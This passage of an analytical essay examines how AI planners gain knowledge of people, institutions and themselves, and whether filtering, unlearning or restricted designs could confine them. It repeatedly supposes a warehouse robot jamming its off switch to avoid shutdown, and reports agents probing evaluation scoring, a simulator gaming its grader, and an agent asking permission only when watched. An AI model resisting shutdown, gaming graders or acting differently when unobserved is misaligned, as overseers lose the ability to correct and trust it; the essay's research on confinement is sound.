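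A separate simulator lets engineers choose what the agent encounters. Zuo and colleagues trained a search agent in 1,000 fictional worlds, where every web page and fact was invented, so it had to search rather than answer from memory. Its score for finding facts on the real web rose from 34.0 to 50.3. In a comparison over the first 60 training steps, an agent trained with a live search engine reached 45.6. The unified design reached 46.2 on the same benchmark from nearly the same starting score, but the training differed too much to show which design is better.

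An engineer who wanted to keep an agent away from off switches could leave them out of its simulated worlds. The agent couldn't practise with them, but it would keep what it had already learned about them from text. Similarly, if a subject were deleted from Dreamer-7B when WebDreamer uses it, GPT-4o would still score the outcomes and could apply its own knowledge of that subject. The unified design has no separate model to restrict, and removing knowledge from the shared weights could also make the agent worse at its job.

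Zuo and colleagues give another reason to train prediction into the model from the start instead of using a separate world model. They cite Qian and others (2026), who found that current agents use a world model poorly when they have to decide for themselves when to consult it.

Assran and colleagues' robot planner still has separate parts: an encoder, a prediction network, a search program and a picture of the goal. It has no learned policy that could contain the same knowledge. Engineers could retrain the prediction network on different robot recordings and leave the rest unchanged. But the encoder was trained on a million hours of internet video, and 62 hours of robot recordings were enough to make it useful for planning. Others with a similarly small amount of data could use the same encoder to build a planner for a different purpose.

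## What pretrained models know about people, institutions and themselves

A robot's model learns how objects move from training on video, while a language model learns more about people from text, because people write mostly about each other. A warehouse planner built on a language model may therefore be able to predict what the supervisor wants and how she will react to a jammed switch, even if its training for the job included nothing about her.

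### Why predicting words rewards knowledge of people

A language model reads the text so far and gives a probability to every possible next word, as *Language models and psychological sciences* explains. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the penalty

−log₂ p,

where p is the probability the model gave to the word that really came next. Suppose a story in the training data contains the sentence "The supervisor saw that the robot had jammed its off switch, so she pulled out the plug." A model that has learned only that a noun comes last might spread its probability over 1,000 nouns, for a penalty of about 10 bits. A model that predicts what a person does about a machine she can't switch off might give "plug" a probability of one half, for a penalty of 1 bit. Over billions of sentences, training favours weights that encode how people behave.

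Training also rewards knowledge of authors, because the rest of a letter is easier to predict if the model has worked out from the first lines that the writer is a lawyer or an angry tenant. Predicting court judgments, minutes and company policies similarly rewards knowledge of organisations. Recent text also describes AI systems and how companies train and test them. *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (2025) attributes language models' ability to imitate people to the large amount of human writing in their training data.

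However, "pulled out the plug" is also a common phrase, so a model could complete it without any information about supervisors. Fluent text is weak evidence of such knowledge, much as legal turns were weak evidence that the taxi networks had learned a map. A better test would use situations that nobody has written about yet.

### Forecasting the results of experiments

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 measured effects. They gave GPT-4 a description of an imaginary respondent and a message from one of the experiments, and asked how that person would answer the survey question. The predicted effect was the difference between the average simulated answers to two messages.

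GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, at least as high as that of human forecasters' predictions. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies, whose results GPT-4 could not have recalled from its training data.

A high correlation shows that the predictions rise and fall with the real effects, but not that they are the right size. If the real effects are 1, 2 and 3 points and the model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect. GPT-4 made roughly this mistake, overestimating effects by a factor of about two, according to Steve Bickley, an economist who reviewed the version published in *Nature*. According to *Der berechenbare Mensch*, a report on the study in the German newspaper taz, human forecasters made the same error. It also reports that the model did considerably worse on 15 large studies with field experiments. Combining the model's forecasts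 with human ones gave better results than either alone, so the human forecasters probably had some knowledge the model lacked.

*Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared how well two generations of model predicted the results of one large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the results at 0.89, close to the 0.87 of a group of 119 experts, while GPT-3.5's correlated at only 0.07. The gap between the models suggests that this ability can appear quickly, though a single study can exaggerate such a gap.

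In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025), an automated system predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments with 78% accuracy, but was less accurate on those about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. The experiments came from well-known economics papers, so some of the results may have been in the model's training data.

Finetuning can also improve a pretrained model's predictions of human behavior. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, finetuned a 14-billion-parameter model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. On studies it had not trained on, its predicted distributions of answers matched the real ones 26% better than before finetuning, and 13% better than GPT-4o's.

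### How much data pretraining replaces

The economists Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, measured pretrained knowledge by the amount of ordinary data that would replace it. Let e_LLM be the language model's error on some prediction task, and let e_N be the error of a conventional algorithm trained on N people. The model's equivalent sample size is the smallest N for which

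e_N ≤ e_LLM.

Gao, Han and Liang tested GPT-4 on the 2021 wave of a long-running American household survey, which became available only after the model's training data ended. GPT-4 received a description of each person, including age, education, job and family, and predicted one further fact. A random forest, an algorithm that averages many decision trees, would need at least 590 observations to match GPT-4 at predicting home ownership, at least 41 for drinking and at least 17 for hourly wages. For smoking, they could not rule out that a single observation would be enough.

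A broadly trained model can therefore be accurate about one aspect of people's lives and nearly useless on another, and its general fluency gives little indication of where it is accurate.

### Predicting one particular person

A planner that deals with a supervisor needs to predict that particular person rather than a representative sample of Americans. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tested how well a model can predict individuals, using 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each person for two hours. The participants then answered surveys, played economic games for money and took part in five experiments. In the current version of the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 received information about each person and predicted their answers. The table gives the results for the General Social Survey,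 which asks about subjects such as politics, religion and family.

| Method | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Always the sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Opus 5.5 with demographic details | 60.4% |
| Opus 5.5 with the interview | 69.4% |
| Opus 5.5 with the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Decision trees trained on other participants' answers | 72.6% |
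| A smaller language model with the interview and survey answers, trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Given only demographic details, one of the strongest models available predicted people's answers hardly better than guessing the most common answer for everybody. The interviews improved predictions by supplying information about the current state. A world model predicts badly without enough of that information, however much it contains about how states change.

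Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped with the interview. They estimate that the interviews still contained the answer to about one question in ten, and a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a workplace supervisor. Such inferences combine a fact about one person with general knowledge from pretraining.

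The results were much worse for the economic games. In the dictator game, a player decides how much of a sum of money to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error was 0.27 with demographic details and 0.29 with the interview and surveys. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. The model overestimated how much people maximise their own earnings, and more information about them did not correct this. A planner with the same bias might predict that the supervisor won't stay late to repair a jammed switch because nobody pays her for it.

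Results were more discouraging in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), which gave a language model each person's answers to over 500 questions. It then compared the model with that person on 164 new outcomes in 19 studies, on subjects from luxury goods to hiring algorithms. Accuracy was 0.748, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.746 when the model had only demographic details, 0.734 when it had no information about the person, and 0.629 for random answers. The average correlation between people and their simulations was only 0.20.

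Peng and colleagues point out that an earlier version of Park and colleagues' study reported a much higher correlation partly because it compared one person's answers across many questions, while Peng and colleagues compared many people's answers to the same question. Most people worry more about their health than about the price of stamps, so a model can predict the pattern of one person's answers without being able to tell two people apart.

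The earlier version also reported accuracy divided by how consistently people repeated their own answers, which gave 85%. Always choosing the most common answer would score 75% by that measure on the current figures (59.3 divided by 79.5).

In a 2026 study described in Revista Bula's *IA já consegue prever o que você vai curtir nas redes*, 27 models predicted how 1,511 Serbian adults would react to 56 social media posts. Their predictions matched 70.7% of the real reactions, while always guessing the most common reaction would have matched 79.3%. On the simpler question of whether a person would like or dislike a post, the best models scored about 65.5% on a measure where guessing gives 50%.

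### What the simulated people get wrong

Models' errors about groups of people show more clearly what their training text leaves out. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) compared respondents simulated by Claude Opus 4.6 with real Americans on nearly 300 questions. The simulated estimates differed from the real ones by 12 percentage points on average.

| Question | Real respondents | Simulated respondents |
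|---|---|---|
| Identify a right guaranteed by the First Amendment | 52% | 98% |
| Identify a central focus of NATO | 56% | 99% |
| Hispanic adults at least somewhat likely to follow the World Cup | 43% | 97% |
| Have heard a lot about data centres | 25% | 3% |
| Accept face coverings for immigration officers | 38% | 17% |

The first two errors probably arise because the model has the answers and still uses them when it imitates someone who doesn't. Few people write that they have no idea what NATO is for, so text contains little evidence of how common such ignorance is. Real respondents were also about four times as likely as simulated ones to choose "not sure". A planner with this flaw would tend to overestimate what the supervisor has noticed.

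*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) also finds that simulated people are too rational, and suggests that training models after pretraining to give helpful and correct answers may cause this. If so, the pretrained model may contain better knowledge of human error than the final model shows.

The World Cup error exaggerates a real difference between groups into a stereotype. The last two errors concern events and debates of early 2026, which the model's training data may not have covered. Errors also vary by model. On a subset of questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 made Americans look more extreme than they are, while Claude Opus 4.6 made them look more moderate.

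Newer models do better in some settings. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 a few examples, then asked it to predict how European groups would answer. Claude got the direction of differences between groups right 80.9% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. On new questions, its predicted distribution would have matched the real one if about 3% of respondents had changed their answers. The questions and measures differ from Pew's, so the errors aren't directly comparable.

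### Centaur and the difference between predicting and simulating

Binz and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, wanted one model of human behaviour for many tasks, whereas programs like AlphaGo handle only one. Their model, Centaur, is a language model further trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. They claimed it could predict and simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be expressed in language. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) reports that this claim has drawn pointed criticism.

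*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found that Centaur predicted people's choices better than the language model it was built on, but could not yet simulate participants faithfully. In prediction, Centaur receives the person's real choices so far and has to predict only the next one, whereas in simulation its own choices become the history for later ones, so errors can compound as they do in any rollout.

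Centaur also did worse on a task outside its training data, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where participants have to work out a hidden card-sorting rule that changes without warning. It kept applying old rules and abandoned correct ones much more often than people do. A model designed for this one task was better at both predicting and simulating people. The difference between predicting and simulating also matters for a planner. If it observes the supervisor after every step, it only needs to predict her next reaction, but a plan that depends on her tenth reaction requires a simulation.

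Results on the two-step task are more favourable. Each first choice usually leads to one of two situations but occasionally to the other, and a second choice there may earn a reward. Some people repeat a first choice that was followed by a reward. Others also consider whether that choice led to its usual situation, which requires a model of the task. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) notes that Centaur reproduces this mixture of strategies, even though it has no explicit mechanism for evaluating first choices with a model.

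*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour without cognition and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity. This is a serious objection to Centaur as a theory of the mind, but it matters less for a planner's reach, because a planner needs correct predictions rather than explanations. It becomes important when a planner creates a situation unlike any in the data, where a model that has learned only regularities may fail without warning.

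### From people to institutions

These experiments score predictions about how people answer questions or make choices in a study. A planner trying to get a permit or a contract has to predict what an institution will do. This should be easier in one respect, because institutions write down their rules and often their reasons. A language model has probably been trained on thousands of court judgments and refund policies, while most people's reasons for refusing a favour are never written down.

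Institutions are harder to predict in other respects. An official applies the rules to facts that may not be public, and an institution's decision can depend on what happened last week. A model used to simulate Pew's respondents overestimated President Trump's approval rating by 12 points, despite years of published figures. A model that makes such errors may also misjudge how elected officials will respond to public opinion. An agent that can read the news could correct some of these errors, just as interviews improved the predictions about individuals.

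Economists already use language models to forecast economic outcomes directly. Gao and colleagues mention several examples, including a 2025 working paper by Chan-Lau, Quach and Shi on the federal funds rate, an interest rate that the US central bank steers. An accurate forecast would be weaker evidence of the model's ability if the bank had announced its intentions or if the rate rarely changes. A fair test would compare the model with a simple rule, such as always predicting no change, just as predictions of individuals should be compared with the most common answer.

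The warehouse robot might need only crude knowledge of institutions to avoid being switched off. It could benefit from predicting that the company will investigate a broken switch but ignore a late delivery. That prediction depends on what companies usually care about, which text often describes, and not on this company's procedures.

### What a model can know about itself

A language model can learn facts about AI systems from text, just as it learns facts about courts. For instance, it may be able to describe how developers reward a model during training or why they test it before release. But to know that it is being tested now, the model has to infer this from its current input.

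*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) uses "situational awareness" to mean a system's awareness that it is an AI system and of whether it is in training or in use. A model could easily know that it is an AI system without knowing whether it is in training or in use. For example, it might explain correctly what a safety test is and still treat an artificial warehouse as a real one.

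Training on other people's writing doesn't guarantee that a model can predict its own behaviour. *Automated Social Science* (2024) used a language model to play the subjects in simulated social experiments, and also asked a model to predict the results. The predicted effects were on average 13.2 times as large as the simulated ones. The subjects were imaginary people, so this isn't a direct test of self-knowledge, and current models may do better. But it suggests that engineers can't learn how a model will behave towards a supervisor just by asking it.

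Behaviour during tests is also evidence of what models know. METR reported in August 2026 that agents under evaluation had mainly been trying to understand how they were scored. They may have been using knowledge of how developers evaluate AI systems. A more sceptical explanation is that earlier training had rewarded looking for the scoring rule, and the agents repeated a habit that had worked. Training can lead a model to exploit a grader even when nothing suggests it has such knowledge, as when Qwen-AgentWorld's simulator began adding phrases that raised its ratings.

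### Strategic awareness

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) defines strategic awareness, the most relevant concept for a planner. A planner has strategic awareness if the models it plans with represent, with reasonable accuracy, the consequences of gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment. Such a planner could answer questions about what would happen if it resisted a shutdown roughly as accurately as a person, and would use the same models to make its plans.

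AlphaGo fails this test because its model covers only the Go board. Carlsmith also thinks self-driving cars fail it, since they predict traffic but little else. He treats strategic awareness as a matter of degree. The warehouse robot's larger model gives it a little strategic awareness, because the model represents how jamming one switch changes what the supervisor can do. The model contains nothing about money, computing power or the law, so the robot could not plan to gain power through any of them.

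A language model might answer Carlsmith's questions well and still lack strategic awareness, which also requires using the answers in planning. Carlsmith says that a hypothetical system like GPT-3 would not qualify merely by having sufficiently sophisticated models. He doesn't require any particular planning algorithm, though. A system qualifies if it behaves enough like one that plans with such models for the same predictions to hold.

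### Recalling knowledge and using it to act

Most of the studies of people fall between these two requirements. GPT-4's success on unpublished experiments shows more than recall, because the model had to apply what it had learned to new cases. But the researchers asked for each prediction, and nothing the model did depended on the result. Much of the success could also come from a few general regularities, such as which kinds of message people tend to find convincing. The drop in accuracy on field experiments somewhat supports this explanation.

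In one part of the *Nature* study, which comes closer to planning, the researchers tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get vaccinated against COVID. Bickley warns that even a model that refuses to write such posts could help somebody choose the most harmful ones from an existing set. This setup is a one-step planner that uses GPT-4 as its world model and searches by comparing the posts. A person supplies the goal, but a few lines of code could compare the posts.

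These overestimates would hardly weaken such a planner. If the model doubles every effect, the best post is still the best, just as an error shared by all of a robot's actions often leaves their ranking unchanged. The error matters when the planner compares different kinds of action. A robot that overestimates how easily it can persuade the supervisor might try to talk her out of using the off switch when jamming the switch would have worked better. For both the posts and the robot, the model would still be predicting what people intend or say, which may differ from what they do.

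Park and colleagues' results also show both recall and inference, but not action. When an interview states an answer, the model only has to find it. When the model infers that a student has no workplace supervisor, it combines the interview with other knowledge, as a planner would have to. The results don't establish whether a model would make the same inference without a survey question to prompt it.

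Engineers could test whether an agent uses its knowledge of people by changing a fact about them and seeing whether its plan changes, as with moving the cable or the switch in the warehouse. Suppose an agent asks its supervisor's permission before it deletes some files. If it stops asking when it learns that she has gone home and nobody else can object, its knowledge of her has affected its actions. But it may be imitating the many people in its training data who ask permission only when somebody is watching, without predicting anything about her. Testing the agent in an unfamiliar situation would help to separate the two explanations, because it would have fewer examples to imitate.

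The weak predictions of individuals offer limited protection for confinement, because an agent that works beside its supervisor every day would learn about her even if she were left out of the training data. Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview, leaving about 24 minutes, and the model still predicted 67.1% of answers correctly, compared with 69.4% from the full two hours. An agent could learn that much about her in a few conversations, and pretraining would supply the general knowledge needed to interpret what it learned.

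## Experiments that withhold knowledge from a model

If a model gets its general knowledge of people from pretraining, engineers might keep that knowledge out by removing it from the training text. Researchers have tried this with narrow technical subjects, mostly to stop users from getting dangerous help. None of them built a planner on the resulting models, but their experiments show how completely engineers can withhold a subject and what they lose by doing so.

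### Removing a subject from the training text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters and tried to keep them from learning a potentially dangerous part of biology. A program discarded every document containing at least two technical terms from a list. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training, including some harmless ones, because the researchers preferred removing too much to removing too little. All the models trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), so those given filtered data trained on some of the remaining text twice.

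Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the standard four-choice test of this knowledge, while random guessing scores 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a harder test, in which the model rated each answer without comparing it with the others. The filtered models scored no better than chance on the harder test, and the researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

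They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens about the missing subject. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 training steps, whereas earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred. Still, the attack was modest, taking about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien later worried that the paper was too optimistic, since filtering is not enough when anyone can download a model and retrain it.

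Adding false information about the subject to the training text worked no better than filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that even false documents made the models familiar enough with biological concepts to guess better.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used a classifier to remove text about weapons capable of mass harm from a model's pretraining data. The model's score on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss elsewhere. They describe this as a reduction of a third, because guessing would score 25%. But the unfiltered model scored less than 9 points above guessing, so it had little harmful knowledge to lose. Although one classifier did best on specially written test documents, adding it made the filter worse, and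 the model's harmful knowledge slightly increased.

It is hard to know how widely companies use such filters. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it filtered hazardous biological knowledge from the training data of its open-weights model. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that the companies are very secretive about their pretraining.

Removing whole documents discards useful text, because an article about farming may contain only one sentence about disease. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology. In the stronger version of their method, a program replaced each medical token with a blank.

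Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and filtering worked better as the models grew. An unfiltered model needed about 1/7,000 of the computation to match the largest filtered model's predictions of medical text. When they removed whole documents instead of tokens, the fraction was about 1/30. The largest filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Removing tokens slightly reduced the models' knowledge of biology but not of other subjects.

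The filtered models recognised medical text almost as well as an unfiltered model did, but they were much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that the models had learned to separate text they could predict from text they couldn't. This made it easier to train them to refuse medical questions. The same distinction might also let a planner treat a withheld subject as unknown and explore it, as Kearns and Singh's algorithm does with unfamiliar states, although nobody has tested this.

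### Unlearning and removable weights

Filtering requires a new training run, which takes a lot of compute for a large model. Unlearning needs less because it starts from a finished model and trains it to do badly on one subject while preserving its performance on the rest. One method, RMU, pushes the model's internal activity towards random noise whenever the text is about that subject.

Rathi and Radford applied the unlearning method RMU to medicine. Immediately afterwards, the model predicted medical text much worse than the filtered models did, but the largest RMU model needed only a thirteenth as much medical text to recover as the model trained with medical tokens removed. O'Brien and colleagues found that another method, circuit breaking, quickly stopped working even when they retrained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Unlearning therefore seems to suppress knowledge more than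 remove it. A developer who used it to confine a planner might accidentally undo the confinement in later training.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, let the model learn the subject, but in weights that engineers can delete. Their method, GRAM, adds a small group of neurons to each layer for each restricted subject. When the training text is about virology, the model makes predictions with both its general weights and the virology neurons, but training sometimes updates only the virology neurons. Most of what the model learns about virology ends up in those neurons, so deleting them removes most of that knowledge.

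In a model with 800 million parameters, deleting a group worked nearly as well as filtering the subject out of the training text, and the model was about as hard to retrain on the subject. A model treated with an unlearning method regained almost all of the knowledge when retrained. GRAM performed about as well as filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters. It did better than filtering when half the training text had no subject labels, because unlabelled virology text still tended to train the virology group.

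Roland and colleagues measured how much knowledge a model had lost relative to an unfiltered model of the same size. But in absolute terms, their larger models were still better than the smaller ones at the withheld subjects, presumably because general knowledge filled part of the gap. Anthropic says some dangerous capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them. It has not tried GRAM on its Claude models, and the experiments measured how well models predicted text, not how well they performed real tasks.

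Researchers could also use removable weights to test directly whether the world model determines how far a planner can reach. They could run the same planner with and without the virology weights and see which goals it can no longer pursue without them.

### Working out what was left out

A filter that removes explicit statements about a subject may still leave traces of it. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI's GPT-2 learned some basic French from English documents, a few of which quoted French phrases.

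In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can piece together a fact that no training document states. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances between familiar cities and five cities identified only by labels such as "City 50337". One distance places an unknown city on a circle, a second usually leaves two possible points, and a third picks one of them. The familiar cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that no nearby city would reveal the answer.

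City 50337 was Paris, and the trained model named the city, its country and its typical food more often than chance, even though the questions included none of the distances. In other tests, models worked out a coin's bias from individual flips, or wrote the formula for a function after training only on its inputs and outputs. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where the researchers compared them, but both were unreliable, and some functions were too hard to infer.

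Recovering a filtered subject should be harder than this, because a model trained without virology would have to reconstruct the subject itself. GPT-3.5 had plenty of information about Paris and lacked only the city's connection to a number. The chance-level scores in *Deep Ignorance* suggest that the filtered models did not reconstruct the missing biology from the rest of science, but a much larger model might get further.

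A model can reconstruct withheld knowledge of an off switch more easily than withheld knowledge of virology. If engineers delete every mention of the supervisor and the switch from the warehouse robot's training records, the records still show when the robot stopped early and what it had done beforehand. As in the original warehouse example, a model that predicts those stops is enough for the robot to plan to jam the switch.

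*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites evidence that a language model can describe behaviour it learned in training, even when no training document describes that behaviour. Removing all text about AI from the training data would therefore still leave the model with some self-knowledge.

Even mathematics textbooks contain information about the world their authors live in. The exercises may involve trains, loans and elections, and the explanations address what human readers are likely to find confusing. Replacing the trains and loans with abstract symbols would probably narrow the knowledge of a model trained on the books, but it is less clear how much useful work such a model could do.

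### How much a few observations reveal

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *That Alien Message* (2008) that a sufficiently intelligent system could infer a great deal from very little data. In his story, the average human has an IQ of 140, and stars begin to flicker once a second in a pattern of bright and dim. After six weeks, the flickers have transmitted about 4.2 million bits, which form a picture. Another picture arrives every ten years.

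Physicists use the first few pictures to work out most of the laws of a universe with five spatial dimensions. Later generations infer the psychology of the aliens who send the pictures, and conclude that the aliens are running Earth as a simulation. The humans pretend to be stupid, get access to the aliens' internet and trick an alien into building machines for them. The story ends only three days, in the aliens' time, after the aliens first speak to the humans. The humans stand for an AI whose makers believed it had too little information to be a threat.

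Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. He accepts that a single bit of data cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. But even at that rate, ten bits could identify one of 1,024 equally likely explanations, and a picture has millions of bits. With AIXI's weighting, a physical law that takes 5,000 bits to write as a program would need only about 5,000 bits of evidence in its favour to become a leading explanation.

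In a reply, a computational physicist who writes as titotal argues that most of the bits in such a video would be useless, because they repeat what earlier ones showed. Once twenty frames have established that the apple accelerates steadily, the next thousand add almost nothing. Many explanations would also fit the video. The ground might push or pull on everything equally, or the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. Gravity between masses would seem an especially poor explanation, because it requires an enormous object outside the picture.

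Two apples falling side by side would seem to count against Newton's theory, because they don't visibly move towards each other. At half a metre apart, their attraction is billions of times weaker than a gentle breeze. Physicists had to build equipment that isolated such forces to measure them. To distinguish Einstein's theory from Newton's, they needed observations such as a discrepancy of about a hundredth of a degree per century in Mercury's orbit. Titotal then reveals that the apple and the grass in the essay's illustrations are computer graphics, made without either theory.

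Yudkowsky and titotal disagree less than they seem to. Yudkowsky claims only that the AI would be considering the theory, while titotal argues against a stronger reading, in which the AI gives it a fairly high probability. A planner that can act could test even an unlikely hypothesis, whereas a passive observer could do little with it. If the warehouse robot's model gives a 5% probability to some hidden cause of its shutdowns, the robot can vary its behaviour and record what happens. Titotal also expects a real AI to have far more data than a few frames.

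Michael Hla tried something similar with a real model in an informal experiment. According to the website AI Productivity, he trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, with references to later physics filtered out, then gave it the observations that had led physicists to quantum mechanics and relativity. The website Mentat reports that the model produced flashes of insight about light but also explained particles "in terms of steam engines and rivers".

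This is weak evidence, since the model was small and both accounts are second-hand. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose assessing AI systems by whether they can independently rediscover known breakthroughs. A clean test would be difficult because old texts can come with modern footnotes or the wrong date, as readers point out in a forum thread with a comment by eqmvii. One of them, gwern, adds that people may have preserved and scanned certain documents because they turned out to be on the right track. The choice of old texts could therefore itself contain a hint.

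### The run-time gap

Filtering controls what a model learns in training, but a planner also receives information while it runs. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtered models could use such information by asking 1,000 questions about the withheld biology. The models did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so they could still use facts they had not learned in training.

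Circuit breaking partly closed this gap, because it disrupts the model's processing of the subject wherever the information comes from. Combining it with filtering gave better protection than filtering alone. But every defence failed when the researchers both retrained a model on the subject and gave it the passage.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company could use the gap by withholding a subject from the model and giving trusted users a database that supplies the missing facts. They also note that giving a model a search engine may add little danger, since a malicious user could search for the same information directly. That does not address the concern of someone trying to confine a planner, because a search engine adds to what the planner itself can aim at, whether or not people could find the same pages.

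For the warehouse robot, the missing fact might be in a maintenance manual, an email or a label on the wall that says "Emergency stop". A general-purpense language model could probably work out the consequences of pressing the button from the label alone. Scattered clues are harder to use at run time. When Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt instead of training on them, GPT-3.5 did worse on every task. But they did not let the model reason in writing, and more recent models would probably do better.

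Engineers who rely on withholding knowledge from a planner therefore also have to control what it reads. *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) distinguishes controls on the training data, on the weights and on the running system, including its inputs and tools. Controls on the running system interfere with the work of an assistant that reads email and searches the web.

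### Why knowledge of people is harder to withhold

So far, researchers have withheld subjects that have distinctive vocabulary, appear in a small share of documents and matter little to most other tasks. In Roland and colleagues' main experiment, each restricted subject had only about 0.25% as much text as the general data. Confining an AI this way would require withholding knowledge of people, institutions and the AI's own situation.

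A list of technical terms can't identify text about people. A filter could look for words such as "she", "asked" and "manager", but it would remove most novels, news reports, letters and court judgments. Even a recipe or a computer program contains instructions that one person wrote for another. If the filter kept only 1% of the 550 billion tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, 5.5 billion would remain, a quarter of what Hla used for his small model. An assistant trained on the remainder would struggle to understand requests, because a request is a statement of what somebody wants.

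Attempts to filter other kinds of text have also been discouraging. O'Brien and colleagues contrast their results with attempts to filter out toxic language, which sometimes left models easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or compliance with harmful requests. Knowledge of people includes many precise facts, but most of it, like those tendencies, is spread across the whole training set.

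Engineers could withhold only some knowledge about institutions. They could remove one company's shutdown procedures as easily as a technical subject, but the general idea that organisations investigate broken equipment appears in too many places to remove.

Text about AI should be easier to filter, because most of it is recent and uses recognisable terms. Chen and colleagues suggest removing research papers that describe how an AI could deceive its developers or sabotage their work. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that models behave better after training on extra text in which AI systems behave well, and that the effect persists through later training. This method does not require removing other text about AI, so the models keep their knowledge of the subject. Nobody appears to have published a test of a large, modern model trained with no text about AI.

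Hla's model comes closest, because its training text predates computers. But that text would still have covered factory overseers, disobedient servants and steam engines that stop when somebody closes a valve. If an engineer connected such a model to the warehouse robot, the model would lack a century of physics and computing, but it would still have access to the idea that a worker can block the valve before the overseer reaches it.

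## Designs that would confine a planner by restricting its model

Engineers can't easily filter knowledge of people out of ordinary training text. Some researchers have proposed systems that would lack this knowledge from the start, and others have proposed cutting a planner off from everything outside a simulation or a sealed room. Most of these designs haven't been built, so the evidence about them is mostly arguments and proofs.

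### Planners without models of minds

*Behaviorist genie*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that could understand objects and technology extremely well but could model minds only in ways its builders had approved. A "genie" here is an advanced AI that carries out a series of limited tasks for a user. "Behaviorist" refers to psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who avoided discussing what happens inside people's heads.

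An AI with such a crude model of its programmers would have trouble deceiving or manipulating them. If the restriction also covered AI minds, the AI would find it harder to redesign itself. There is also an ethical reason for the restriction, since a sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be conscious.

To enforce the restriction, the AI would need to detect reliably when a problem involves minds, which is hard because people affect nearly everything around them. A warehouse robot that predicts where the parcels will be tomorrow morning is partly predicting what the night shift will do. Alternatively, people could approve each new subject before the AI models it. Arbital warns that this would take constant vigilance, especially if the AI tried to build a new model of people every second and somebody had to check each one by hand.

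Yudkowsky acknowledges that builders would still have to solve most of the problem of making an AI accept correction. He also considers the restriction very severe, because it rules out obvious ways for the AI to help work out what people value.

In a comment on Arbital, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano doubts that anyone would give up so much ability for safety unless the world became very well coordinated and every reasonable alternative had failed. He also doubts that the restriction makes the problem much easier. He argues that if an AI is safe only as long as it doesn't think about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble in some other way.

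### Bugs and independent audits

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) in effect give a partial reply to Christiano. Even builders with a sound theory may make mistakes implementing it, and the damage then depends partly on what the AI knows. If a bug reversed the sign of its objective, an AI built to solve puzzles would try to solve as few as possible, which would be a nuisance. An AI built to satisfy human preferences would try to satisfy them as little as possible, which could be a catastrophe, but it would need a model of those preferences to do the most harm.

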